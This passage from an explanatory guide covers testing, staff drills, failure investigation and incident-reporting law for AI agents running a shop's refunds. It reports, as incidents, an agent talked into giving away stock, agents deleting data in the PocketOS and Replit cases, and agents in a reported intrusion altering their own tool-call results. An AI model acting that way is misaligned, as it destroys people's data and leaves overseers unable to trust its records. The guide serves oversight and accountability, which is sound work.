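The result of a single test depends a good deal on who built it. Wang, Alam and colleagues had a second model rebuild tests of 11 incidents from the incident records, without seeing the first versions. Harm occurred at similar rates overall, in 11 of 30 sessions with the new versions and 11 of 33 with the old. But only six of the 11 pairs of tests gave the same result on whether the incident recurred. For its most expensive hazards, the shop should have two people build the test separately.

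Simulated sessions are also short, with a median of 3 to 12 turns in these experiments, depending on the model. Some failures take far longer to develop. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent based on Anthropic's Claude that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers gradually talked it into cutting prices to zero and giving away stock, until the business went broke. A test of any single sale might have missed the problem. The opening weeks, when a clerk approves every refund, are therefore part of the test, and the shop should compare the agent's proposals from the final week of that period with those from the first.

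### Drills for the people

The tests above leave out most of what staff have to do. Each of these drills needs a date, an owner and a written result.

| Drill | What staff do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered request | Leave a held refund unanswered during working hours, then again on a Saturday | Whether the money stays put, and when the manager hears |
| Absent reviewer | Take the clerk off the rota without warning, then her deputy | Whether the request reaches the deputy, and whether the agent pauses when both are away |
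| Stop command | Stop a bulk deletion in a test mailbox from a phone | How many messages the agent deletes after the alarm, and whether anything resumes after a restart |
| Restore from backup | Rebuild the order database on an empty machine | The hours it takes, and how many orders are missing |

The stop drill should use a job with subordinate agents and queued retries, since those can continue after the main agent stops. The restore drill has to end with a working database, not just a message that last night's backup succeeded.

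A reviewer can also be present and still miss errors. The shop can plant ten wrong refunds in the clerk's queue over a fortnight, with the harness set to block them even if she approves them. Staff should know that errors will be planted, but not when. If she catches all ten, the lower Wilson bound on her detection rate is 10 ÷ (10 + 3.84), or 72%. That is well below the 95% that seemed plausible for a short queue, so the shop should keep planting errors after launch.

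### Investigating a failure

Suppose that, after launch, the agent refunds rugs instead of lamps to nine customers over a weekend, and the clerk finds out on Monday.

She first contains the problem by revoking the payment key and cancelling anything in the queue. She should not wipe or rebuild the agent's machine until someone has copied it. OpenAI's responders lost the agents' message board that way in July.

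Someone then preserves the harness log, the payment company's records and the sent mail, along with the model version, harness version, system prompt and tool descriptions in use that weekend. The agent must not be able to edit any of this. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, cited by Hua and colleagues, found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

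Hua and colleagues' insurance design makes later tampering detectable. After each new record, the software computes a hash of all n records so far,

hₙ = H(T₁, T₂, … Tₙ),

then signs it and sends it to the user. If somebody later edits record 12, the log no longer matches any hash from the twelfth onwards. The hash can't show that record 12 was true when the harness wrote it, so the investigator still has to compare the log with the payment company's records.

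Investigators next need to reconstruct the state just before the first wrong refund: which payments existed, what the lookup returned, what text was in the context and what the harness had cut from the history. If the reconstruction is good enough, they can have the same model repeat the step.

That makes it possible to test a suspected cause. If the investigator thinks the agent picked the rug because the lookup tool lists the newest payment first, she can rerun the step several times as it was and several times with only the order of the list changed. Wang, Alam and colleagues set a demanding standard for such comparisons. The original step must cause harm in at least three of five repeats. The change must cut the rate of harm by at least half, the 95% intervals for the two rates must not overlap, and a neutral note of the same length must not have the same effect.

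With five repeats of each version, the intervals stop overlapping only if harm falls from all five runs to none, so the shop should run more repeats. By this standard, the researchers found at least one cause in 118 of 208 harmful sessions. Another 14 were slips that the same model seldom repeated. The input may contain nothing to correct after a slip like that, so the shop needs a control that catches the wrong refund.

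The shop should start notifying the people affected as soon as it knows who they are, even if the cause is still unclear. The message should explain what happened, what the shop has done and how to reach a person. The ledger may also lead the shop to people who never wrote to the agent, like the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list and never learned why. The shop should also tell any supplier whose default settings contributed to the failure.

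Finally, the shop changes the design and reruns the test that reproduced the fault. If the fix is to restrict the refund tool to the order the customer named, wrong refunds should stop and correct ones should continue. The shop then adds the test to the launch suite so that a later model or harness can't bring the fault back unnoticed.

### What incident reports usually omit

Published reports often lack the facts needed to investigate a failure. Wang, Alam and colleagues found that the reports seldom give the model version, the system prompt, the harness, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful step. Of the 51 reported failures that the five current models did not repeat in the main runs, 11 needed a product detail the report had left out.

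Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that neither of the two public repositories they used records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the result or who was harmed. The shop's own report could include all of these details.

| Field | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, and the date the shop adopted it |
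| System prompt and harness | The full text, and the version running that weekend |
| Earlier conversation and last tool output | The customer's email, and a lookup that listed the £85 rug first |
| Autonomy level | The agent acted alone, and made four tool calls after the email arrived |
| Checkpoint | None for refunds up to £100 |
| Reversibility | The shop can ask for the money back but cannot take it |
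| Who bore the harm | The shop paid out £765 in error, and nine customers waited for the right refund |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) would add how the company detected the failure, how long that took, whether it had seen similar incidents, and how quickly it told those affected.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

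- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

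The PocketOS deletion fits none of these categories. An agent that lies to its user doesn't either, because the last category covers only deception of the developer. The duty to report falls on the company that trained the model, so a business that deploys someone else's model doesn't have to report its agent's failures under this law. Members of the public can use the state's reporting portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the same definition applies to their reports.

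Even the Hugging Face intrusion apparently fell outside the law. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it arguably did, because it injured nobody and it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or shown a greater catastrophic risk. According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". METR published its evidence of altered tool results later that month, which strengthens the case for deception, but greater catastrophic risk remains harder to show.

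AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws passed in New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Any gap in that definition therefore exists in all three laws.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to capture every security breach at an AI company. This is reasonable, since an office that receives too many minor reports could miss a serious one. But Arnold and Llerena reply that lawmakers can require more reports when each one needs so little information. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. None of the fields in the shop's table is required.

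The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly summaries, which begin in January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so other companies will learn little from them about how to deploy an agent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists getting enough information on serious incidents among the tasks the state still faces. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

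Agreeing on a threshold for reporting incidents can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that a 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure still lacks a settled definition of what companies must report.

The EU's AI Act covers some deployed systems as well as models. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. But the article will have little practical effect before December 2027, because the EU has postponed its main high-risk rules. Even then, it would probably not cover the PocketOS and Replit deletions, because general coding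 agents are not on the high-risk list.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The shop does not have this duty either. A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act, and METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the code's safety chapter.

The rule most likely to bind the shop comes from general data protection law and was not written for AI. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and Britain's version of it, an organisation has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Accidental loss counts as well as disclosure, so an agent that wipes customer records, or emails one customer's order history to another, could trigger the duty. The nine rug refunds would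 not, because they exposed no personal data and destroyed no records. Unless the shop chooses to publish its report, another retailer using the same payment tool may have to discover the fault for itself.
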